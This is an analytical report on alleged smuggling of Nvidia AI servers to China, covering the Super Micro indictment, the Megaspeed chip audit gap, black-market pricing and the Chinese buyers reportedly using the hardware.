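Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes the prosecutors' most detailed allegations, which concern what happened after Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao to get servers for Megaspeed despite the hold, and on about 1 April he thanked Shao for "bringing big business". When Sun pointed out that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's checks,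 Liaw allegedly asked him to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June. In July, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation of servers. "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" he wrote. AP also reports that Liaw had pushed for a faster review from compliance staff who raised concerns about suspicious purchases.

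If the texts are authentic and complete, they are stronger evidence against Liaw than anything in the March case. An executive who hurries an order for a customer in Southeast Asia may believe that the customer is genuine. Ordering through a third company in another country, for a buyer that the executive's own employer has blocked, is much harder to explain innocently. Liaw's lawyers have not yet been able to answer these allegations at trial, and messages that prosecutors select for an indictment can look different in context.

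The Japanese order also suggests a limit to licensing by country. The November 2026 rule does not cover India or Japan, a close US ally, so a seller shipping to either country still relies largely on the customer's word.

The quantities are less clear. More than 1,000 servers would hold over 8,000 chips and cost more than $250 million at Epoch AI's implied price. But prosecutors allege that Liaw asked Sun to arrange the order, so Super Micro may never have filled it. An order from a Japanese company would also seem to fall outside the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent. In April, Epoch AI concluded that Company-1 and Megaspeed were probably different companies, and that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. If prosecutors are right, Megaspeed was also seeking Super Micro servers, so the two cases may overlap.

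Prosecutors say that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems, and that Megaspeed's customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) goes further in one passage, describing the chips as having gone to the military itself. The quoted statements do not specify what any customer did with the servers, and a conglomerate with military ties could use them for non-military purposes.

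Megaspeed has said it is conducting an internal investigation and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". The indictment describes it as a company that claims to provide cloud services and facilitates diversion.

### Pleas, and the companies not charged

| Person or company | Alleged or acknowledged role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker who staged the dummy servers | Pleaded guilty on 8 October; awaiting sentence |
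| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro co-founder who directed the orders | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Super Micro manager in Taiwan who helped to defeat the audits | Fugitive |
| Shuwei Shao | Financed and shipped servers for Megaspeed | Fugitive, believed to be in China |
| Megaspeed | Alleged recipient, with its customers | Not a defendant in this case; denies wrongdoing |
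| Super Micro | Made and sold the servers | Not charged; says that it was deceived |
| Nvidia | Designed the chips | Not charged |

Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three he faced in March. He pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. A participant who faces punishment for his admission has now confirmed that there was a conspiracy to export servers illegally. His plea does not prove Liaw's part in the conspiracy, because a jury may not treat one person's guilty plea as evidence against another, although prosecutors could call Sun as a witness.

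Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial was due in November. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might matter to his defence. Liaw, Chang and Shao each face the same three conspiracy charges, with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

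Super Micro has not been charged, but it could still face criminal liability. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs if they act at least partly for the company's benefit. Company-1's orders brought Super Micro a great deal of revenue, and Liaw was on Super Micro's board. Prosecutors have nonetheless presented the company as a target of the deception, which fits the evidence that its compliance staff imposed holds and that the defendants went to great trouble to get round them.

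The company says the same. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that the three men's alleged conduct broke company policy and that they had deceived Super Micro too. The company suspended Liaw and Chang and dropped Sun as a contractor, and Liaw resigned from the board. Its independent directors opened an investigation into the alleged conduct and the wider export compliance programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the investigators would almost certainly interview Liang. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

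In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, and it paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three US agencies. The goods had gone through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. Gerut points out that this resembles the alleged China scheme, in which a buyer in a permitted country also hid the real customer. The Iran case is weak evidence about what the company knew in 2025, because it is two decades old, involved six shipments, and led to no charges against the founders. But Super Micro almost certainly knew that smugglers use intermediaries in this way.

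The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), and Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Huang told the Senate that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the "customer's customer's customer". In this case the alleged diversion was one step closer to Nvidia, because Company-1 bought directly from Super Micro, an Nvidia customer.

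### Could the Thai buyer have used the servers?

Prosecutors did not name Company-1 in March, but press reports have identified OBON, a company in Bangkok, as a candidate. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reporting that OBON received servers worth roughly $2.5 billion or more. He notes that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

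The estimate is easy to reproduce. Epoch AI's 80,000 chips would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 system at about 10 kilowatts at full load and the B200 version at about 14. With 5,000 of each:

- the Hopper servers would draw up to 50 megawatts
- the B200 servers would draw up to 70 megawatts
- cooling and electrical losses, at a typical 30% or so, would add 36 megawatts

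Together the servers would need about 156 megawatts at full load. Servers seldom all run at full load, but even at 70% they would need around 109 megawatts. If "a few hundred" megawatts means 300 to 500, one little-known company would have needed roughly a fifth to a half of the country's data centre capacity, most of which was presumably already rented.

This makes it very hard to believe that OBON was the end user, even without evidence from inside the scheme. It also explains why someone might have forged leases, since anyone at Super Micro who knew the size of the orders could have done the same calculation, and the leases would have countered their doubts.

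The check cannot show where the servers went. The same shortage of power would exist if OBON had resold them to a data centre in Malaysia, or had kept them in boxes while waiting for a new building. Storing $2.5 billion worth of servers would be strange, since AI servers lose value quickly, but that was apparently what the auditors were meant to believe had happened. National capacity figures can also miss private sites and those under construction. The argument applies to OBON only if OBON is Company-1, and that identification rests on press reports.

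The check also doesn't give a reliable figure for the number of servers diverted. A fifth of the servers, roughly the share by value that prosecutors explicitly say went to China, would need about 30 megawatts at full load, which a Thai operator could plausibly find. The calculation is much more useful when it uses the buyer's own contracted power supply instead of a national total. A customer can run about 640 such servers, worth around $160 million, for each 10 megawatts it can prove it has. Company-1 would have needed nearly 160 megawatts to run everything it bought.

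## The Megaspeed case: an audit that could not find 50,000 chips

Prosecutors allege that most of the servers in the Super Micro case went to China. In December 2026 they linked Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, to that scheme, but it is unclear how many of Megaspeed's chips were ever missing. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia says it later identified "substantially" all of the other 50,000. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and prosecutors have not publicly charged it.

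### Who owned Megaspeed, and who paid

Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware. It began operating in 2023 and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It installed Nvidia servers in data centres there and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time.

Megaspeed's ownership matters because exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the chips are going. C4ADS traced the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China, which is weaker than a finding that the parent is Chinese. Grunewald adds that New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 met only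 two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, agreed in sworn testimony to two House committees on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). A committee aide said that Megaspeed had no reported revenue when it applied to become a customer, and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. New cloud companies often start without revenue, so these facts don't prove much on their own. But a seller can ask a company with no revenue where it is getting the money for billions of dollars' worth of servers.

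Much of the money seems to have come from Alibaba. Grunewald cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reuters later reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), they show large deposits from Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.45 million per unit in each case.

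In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 modules with GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, for $804 million, plus $136 million of extra components. That is $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million with the components. At those prices a "module" must be a full rack, which holds 72 chips. The Apex deposits were therefore roughly equal to the price of the hardware that Apex planned to rent. Tenants don't usually pay that much in advance, so the arrangement looks more like a customer financing a purchase in someone else's name.

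The records don't establish that it was one, though. Reuters could not determine which transactions went ahead, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained US licences. InternetUA's summary of the Reuters story, *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), notes that the records also don't prove that any hardware reached China. Alibaba says Apex has never broken US export rules.

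### How the 50,000 was counted

Bloomberg's figure of 136,000 chips is based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data, according to Crypto News Navigator. More than half of the chips were Blackwells. The hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 a chip. The chip count is a minimum partly because Megaspeed also had a business in Thailand, which those records would not cover.

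Nvidia carried out its audit at the US government's request and found 86,000 chips. About 37% of the imports, worth $1.7 billion at the average price, were unaccounted for. The 50,000 therefore appears to be the difference between the number of chips that customs records show arriving over almost three years and the number inspectors could find on the days they visited.

The amount of computing power depends on which chips were missing. Fifty thousand H100s or H200s would be 50,000 H100e, and the same number of B200s would be about 125,000. If every chip had gone to China, they would make up 8% to 19% of Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggled computing power. Epoch AI lists "diverted or missing" chips together in its allegations, then adjusts the total for allegations that may be false or overstated.

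The internal records offer a partial check on the customs figure. Speedmatrix's largest listed orders from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur, include 3,450 H100 servers and 3,066 H200 servers. These cost about $244,000 each, the usual price of an eight-chip machine, so they would hold some 52,000 chips. The 249 GB300 racks would add about 18,000. Together, these few orders would make up around half of the customs count of 136,000, which makes that count plausible but does not confirm it. If Aivres filled the orders, it should have serial numbers for tens of thousands of the chips.

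### What Nvidia found afterwards

Nvidia gave its later assurance after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses. Grunewald notes that the company has not said how many chips it found there, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that it "counted every one".

Teter's testimony was more cautious. He said that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if staff counted boxes or racks and inferred the number of chips from the labels. But the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly built to pass that kind of count.

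Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. There are innocent explanations, such as a tenant that leased the space under another name or moved out before reporters called. But if Nvidia's staff saw servers at those two sites, they should have records of which ones.

Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Because Megaspeed is the law firm's client, the census will be more credible if the firm gives BIS the serial numbers and lets someone else repeat the count.

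### What could explain a gap

| Explanation | What points to it in this case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Boxed equipment in Malaysia; new data centre space due in 2026 | Opening boxes, reading serial numbers and switching on a random sample |
| Transit | Imports continued until about the time of the audit | Shipping papers, then the same serial numbers at the destination |
| Resale within the region | Megaspeed's units traded servers with each other | Sales contracts, and the chips in the new owner's racks |
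| Double counting | Overlapping entries in the internal records | Matching serial numbers across invoices and customs entries |
| Diversion to China | US officials' suspicions; press reports of chips in Shanghai | Onward shipping records, or the serial numbers turning up in China |

Many of the chips the audit could not find may have been in storage. In August 2025 Megaspeed was discussing a $781 million deal for a 100-megawatt site in Malaysia, which would open in two phases during 2026. On the same assumptions as the power estimate for Company-1, 100 megawatts would run about 6,400 eight-chip servers, or 51,000 chips. All 136,000 chips would need about 265 megawatts. A company that bought chips faster than it could find power might well have had tens of thousands in boxes at the end of 2025. But the deal was a proposal, and the match between 51,000 and the 50,000 chips not found is probably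 a coincidence, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

Anyone who adds up the $13.3 billion in the internal records as if it were all hardware will count many machines twice. One entry is a $1.1 billion agreement to supply Apex with 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia rates a 72-chip GB300 rack at about 180 petaflops for dense 16-bit work, and 249 such racks come to exactly 44,820, so the racks in the $804 million purchase are almost certainly the ones in the Apex agreement. Megaspeed also bought 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million and had a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 computing modules.

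The customs count has a narrower version of this problem, because a server that moves from Malaysia to Indonesia can appear as an import in both countries. Reuters describes one internal transfer of 200 H200 servers, which hold about 1,600 chips, or 3% of the gap. Double counting could explain the whole gap only if more than a third of the recorded imports were repeats.

The most useful evidence would be a list of serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, because inspectors could then look for specific chips instead of comparing their count with a customs total. They could read the numbers from running servers rather than from stickers. They would also need to visit all the sites at about the same time, or seal the servers they had counted, so that the owner couldn't move servers between warehouses to have them counted twice.

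An inspector can rule out a large fraud without checking every box. If 10% of the boxes in a warehouse contain dummies, an inspector who opens 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If only 1% contain dummies, the inspector has to open about 300 for a similar chance. Sampling doesn't work if the customer chooses the boxes or refuses to let the inspector open them.

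### When Nvidia stopped selling

According to Teter, Megaspeed did refuse. Nvidia's staff reported that they could not open crates at a site in Malaysia because Megaspeed said the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. Teter testified, according to Inquisitr, that he ordered a block in October 2025 because his staff could not see everything, whatever the reason.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) instead dated the block to June 2025 in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson also told the Financial Times that the company had blocked Megaspeed in June. Teter said Nvidia never told the government that the block was in June, and suggested that officials may have read the date in the press. That doesn't explain why Nvidia's own spokesperson gave the same date.

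The public evidence doesn't settle the date, but October looks somewhat more likely for the formal block. Teter testified under oath that he ordered it, and he tied it to a specific event. Jensen Huang also told the Senate that the refusal to open boxes was the reason for the block. But Teter said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October", so Nvidia may have paused some sales in June and added Megaspeed to its no-sell list later. The dated entry in Nvidia's customer system would resolve this.

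The July order for GB300 racks looks different depending on when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. If the block came in June, Megaspeed ordered $804 million worth of Nvidia's newest chips from a server maker a month after Nvidia had cut it off. If it came in October, Nvidia kept Megaspeed as an approved customer for about five months after BIS had asked for its sales records. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the block, as reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is so close to the value of the July order that these may be the same goods.

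A server maker might still sell to a company that Nvidia has blocked. Teter testified that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are but does not automatically tell the server makers when it adds a company to the no-sell list, according to the index to his testimony in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). He accepted that Nvidia must not supply a server maker if it knows the machines will go to a cloud company that is diverting chips. Having accepted that duty, Nvidia could easily send its server makers the list.

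### What Nvidia's executives said they knew

Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, is not related to Jensen Huang.

Huang answered questions from the two House committees on 1 December 2026 and from the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In his statement to the House, he said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. In the Senate version, he said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate version, which concerns only what he believed at the time.

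The House committees' Republican majority said that in the closed interview the witness did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the witness had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. That admission was about diversion in general, not Megaspeed.

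He said in the Senate that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and reported no evidence of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up at data centres in Shanghai. Serial numbers confirming those reports would be much stronger evidence of diversion than the audit gap, because they would place particular chips in China.

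The two executives disagree about when Huang, the chief executive, learned of the block. Huang told the House that he found out "quite a bit later". Teter, who testified the next day, said that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision. They were closer on the main question, which was whether they knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China. Teter's answer was, "I don't think I know that even today".

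Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority. The committee listed this under questionable compliance standards. But 50 chips would fill about six servers and make up 0.04% of Megaspeed's imports. Any count of a stock that large will contain small errors, but such errors would not explain a gap of 37%.

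### The government's investigation

BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia knew that the Commerce Department had done post-shipment checks on the company late that year. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

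Nvidia contacted the investigators too. Teter testified that after a meeting about a Singaporean investigation into Alice Huang, senior colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to enforcement officials. They reportedly told him that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". He also told Megaspeed's lawyer about these conversations, so the company under investigation was hearing about BIS from its main supplier, even if Teter had learned little.

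On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, on the Entity List. By default, it will refuse any licence to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS does not say in the rule that diversion occurred. The US and Singaporean investigations were continuing when *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) described the listing.

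Nvidia says that until then it had no formal instruction to stop. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. This defence has some force, because BIS could have sent such a letter at any time. But a seller that knows a violation is coming has a duty not to proceed with the sale, even if it hasn't received a letter.

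### The report of 240,000 chips

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Alice Huang helped to arrange shipments in which Chinese companies brought some 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion or more, into China. According to Grunewald, the report's sources were two people who know Huang, and it is unclear how far the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

The numbers are at least consistent with each other, since they imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, close to the average in Megaspeed's customs records. If all the chips were H100s, they would amount to more than a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power. If they were A100s, they would be equivalent to only about 72,000 H100s, although $31,000 would be a high price for an A100.

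The audit puts a rough limit on the overlap. If Nvidia found 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips in Southeast Asia, at most about 50,000 of the imports could already have gone to China. At least 190,000 of the 240,000 would then have come from elsewhere, such as other companies' purchases or Megaspeed imports that the customs records missed. If Nvidia is also right that it later identified nearly all of the 50,000, almost none of the 240,000 came from the stock it audited. The larger claim would then depend on the two unnamed sources, with little support from Megaspeed's import records.

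## How smuggled chips are sold and used inside China

Reselling smuggled AI chips is legal in China, so traders advertise them, and reporters can observe part of the trade by asking for a price. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware review outlet, describes what Washington calls a black market as "simply a 'market'" there. Beijing sometimes obstructs the trade. It ordered China's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Express Tribune. But the order seems to pose little risk to a trader selling a server in Shenzhen, because it concerned big companies' purchases.

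### What reporters found

In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many handled dozens of chips a month. In August, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them. Epoch AI uses such counts in its estimate of total smuggling. They can overstate supply, because several brokers may advertise the same chips, or chips they have not yet found.

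Individual deals are more informative, because one large deal can exceed the sales of many small stores. Traders told the New York Times that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. One trader showed reporters evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*.

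In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors had sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. It based this on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation*. The distributors were in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui, and the B200 was the chip most in demand. Some sellers advertised on the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu and were already taking orders for the B300, which Nvidia had not yet launched, according to TechChannel News' *Despite US curbs, $1b in Nvidia AI chips smuggled into China*.

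One Anhui company, Gate of the Era, had sold nearly $400 million of B200 racks since mid-May, at $489,000 each (Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*). At that price, a "rack" presumably held one eight-chip server, so the company would have sold about 800 servers, containing roughly 6,500 chips.

Reuters could not verify the $1 billion figure. The Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in or knew about the sales, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Prosecutors may also have counted some of the same servers. Epoch AI notes that the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Super Micro products, and the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly went to China at about the same time. Adding the two figures could count the same machines twice,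 once when they left Southeast Asia and again when they went on sale.

Gamers Nexus investigated the smaller end of the trade. It spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Taipei and other cities and filmed more than 12 hours of interviews. Each source led to at least one other, until the team had met people at every stage from smuggler to user. They included middlemen, repairers, and a Chinese national living in the United States who bought graphics cards, removed the processors and shipped them to Chinese companies. Several people answered the same question with the idiom "open one eye, close one eye", which means to turn a blind eye. The interviews are good evidence of how the trade works, but they can't show how many AI chips pass through it.

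By September 2026, reporting on the trade described sales in the billions of dollars (Ferreira 2026, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). This is consistent with the Financial Times figure, which would have come to $4 billion a year if the pace had continued.

### Prices and US enforcement

In 2024 smuggled chips sold at a moderate premium. Epoch AI estimates that the $103 million shipment would have cost about $50 million from the server maker. Another broker sold 4,800 chips for $230 million, compared with a maker's price of $180 million. The Financial Times found that year that high-end Nvidia chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

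Nvidia chip prices in China rose sharply in 2026. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* attributed the April increase to a crackdown on smuggling and a rush for the best chips. The first Super Micro indictment had become public in March. 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a Chinese technology report, also blamed US action against indirect imports for the price in June. Prices had jumped again by 9 November, when *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was limiting its overseas partners' GPU rentals to Chinese customers.

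Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) still described Blackwell chips as easy to find in Shenzhen. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting, cited Shenzhen resellers who said B300 servers had sold out. Buyers who wanted hardware immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s.

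| Date | Hardware | Reported price in China | Compared with US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Advanced Nvidia chips | About $50,000 a chip | About 2 times | The Decoder; Epoch AI |
| Mid-2025 | B200 server | $489,000 | 1.5 times | Quartz; Financial Times |
| April 2026 | B300 server | Nearly $1 million | Not given | Semafor |
| June 2026 | B300 server | $1.1 million | Nearly 3 times | 快科技 |
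| 9 November 2026 | B300 server | $2.8 million | Not given | Downing |
| 26 November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 times | Ferreira |
| 3 December 2026 | B300 server | $3 million, but out of stock | Not given | 方 |

Most of the 2026 figures are asking prices, and the mark-up depends on which US price a reporter uses. If $3.4 million is five to six times the US price, the US price is $570,000 to $680,000, but the June report put it at $400,000.

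The November rule on remote access cannot explain most of the increase, because the price had reached $2.8 million by 9 November, before the rule took effect. Buyers may have expected the rule, and Nvidia's own limits on rentals would have pushed customers towards buying hardware.

Rental prices suggest the shortage is specific to China. The cost of renting a B300 there rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, while the US rate fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. If worldwide demand were the cause, both prices should have risen.

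Scarcity has also raised the price of older hardware. A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June, after the smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

Successful enforcement would raise prices, but high prices don't show how many chips still get through. Demand inside China has also grown, partly because renting abroad has become harder. The B300 shortage may be temporary. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule. Some might come from data centres that can no longer serve Chinese tenants. If so, a rule meant to stop remote access could supply smugglers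 with second-hand servers.

### AI companies

Chinese borrowers sometimes pledge AI servers as security for loans, and the lenders' filings have become a useful source of information about this hardware. According to filings found by Bloomberg, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, signed a deal in August 2026 to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. The deal was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% above the US rate.

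According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the servers Moonshot rented belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing distributor of DJI drones, which had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) for the purchase, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. The documents don't show how the drinks company obtained the servers.

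Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate, that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, and that it did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers, and Super Micro said it did no business with them. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US export licence.

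The filings are fairly good evidence that the servers exist, because a bank lending $30 million against them had reason to check. They are weaker evidence of who the tenant is, because a borrower might exaggerate its link to a famous AI company to get a loan. The later removal of Moonshot's name could be either a correction or an attempt to hide the deal. If each server holds eight chips, the deal covers only 256 chips, far fewer than companies normally use to train a leading model.

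In a July 2026 social media post, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made a broader accusation. He said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He did not say for certain what the company used the servers for. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

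Loan filings also place Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged equipment there for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan, and the documents list the serial number of a GB300 rack. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a second firm described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a lender owned by a Shanghai government agency.

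The serial number makes this claim unusually easy to check. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, which should know who first bought it, but the trace does not show that Megaspeed ever owned it. Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). The loan was more than four times what Megaspeed's subsidiary agreed to pay for each GB300 rack in 2025. The bank may also have lent against other equipment, or valued the rack at roughly Chinese resale prices.

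Such racks also weaken Nvidia's former argument, made by Jensen Huang, that they were too big to smuggle. One stands about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but smugglers can move it as ordinary freight or take it apart.

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had built its new model with thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had allegedly dismantled servers abroad and brought the chips into China. DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

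In November 2026, researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) points out that the developers may have used data centres abroad. Such evidence can help identify the type of chip but cannot show which country the chip was in, so it does little to settle the DeepSeek allegation.

### Universities and military users

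Public institutions leave better records than private companies, although the quantities of chips recorded are tiny. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in procurement contracts cost about $30,000 each on average. Even at the inflated price of June 2026, an A100 in an eight-chip server would have cost around $10,000, so the 56 probably included a good number of newer chips.

Most of the contracts and tenders that C4ADS describes have ordinary stated purposes. Peking University's Health Science Centre bought equipment for medical AI. Shanghai Maritime University sought ten gaming cards and two A800s (a version of the A100 made for China) to control a container terminal remotely, but had not awarded the contract. Minzu University bought a facial recognition server for "smart" classrooms. C4ADS considers that purchase a particular concern because of China's record of using facial recognition against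 ethnic minorities.

C4ADS also found that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These ties are often loose. Peking University's are "indirect", and Shanghai Maritime University has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. Such ties are a reason to ask what a chip is for, but they don't show that the military uses it. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that buyers also included universities on US blacklists.

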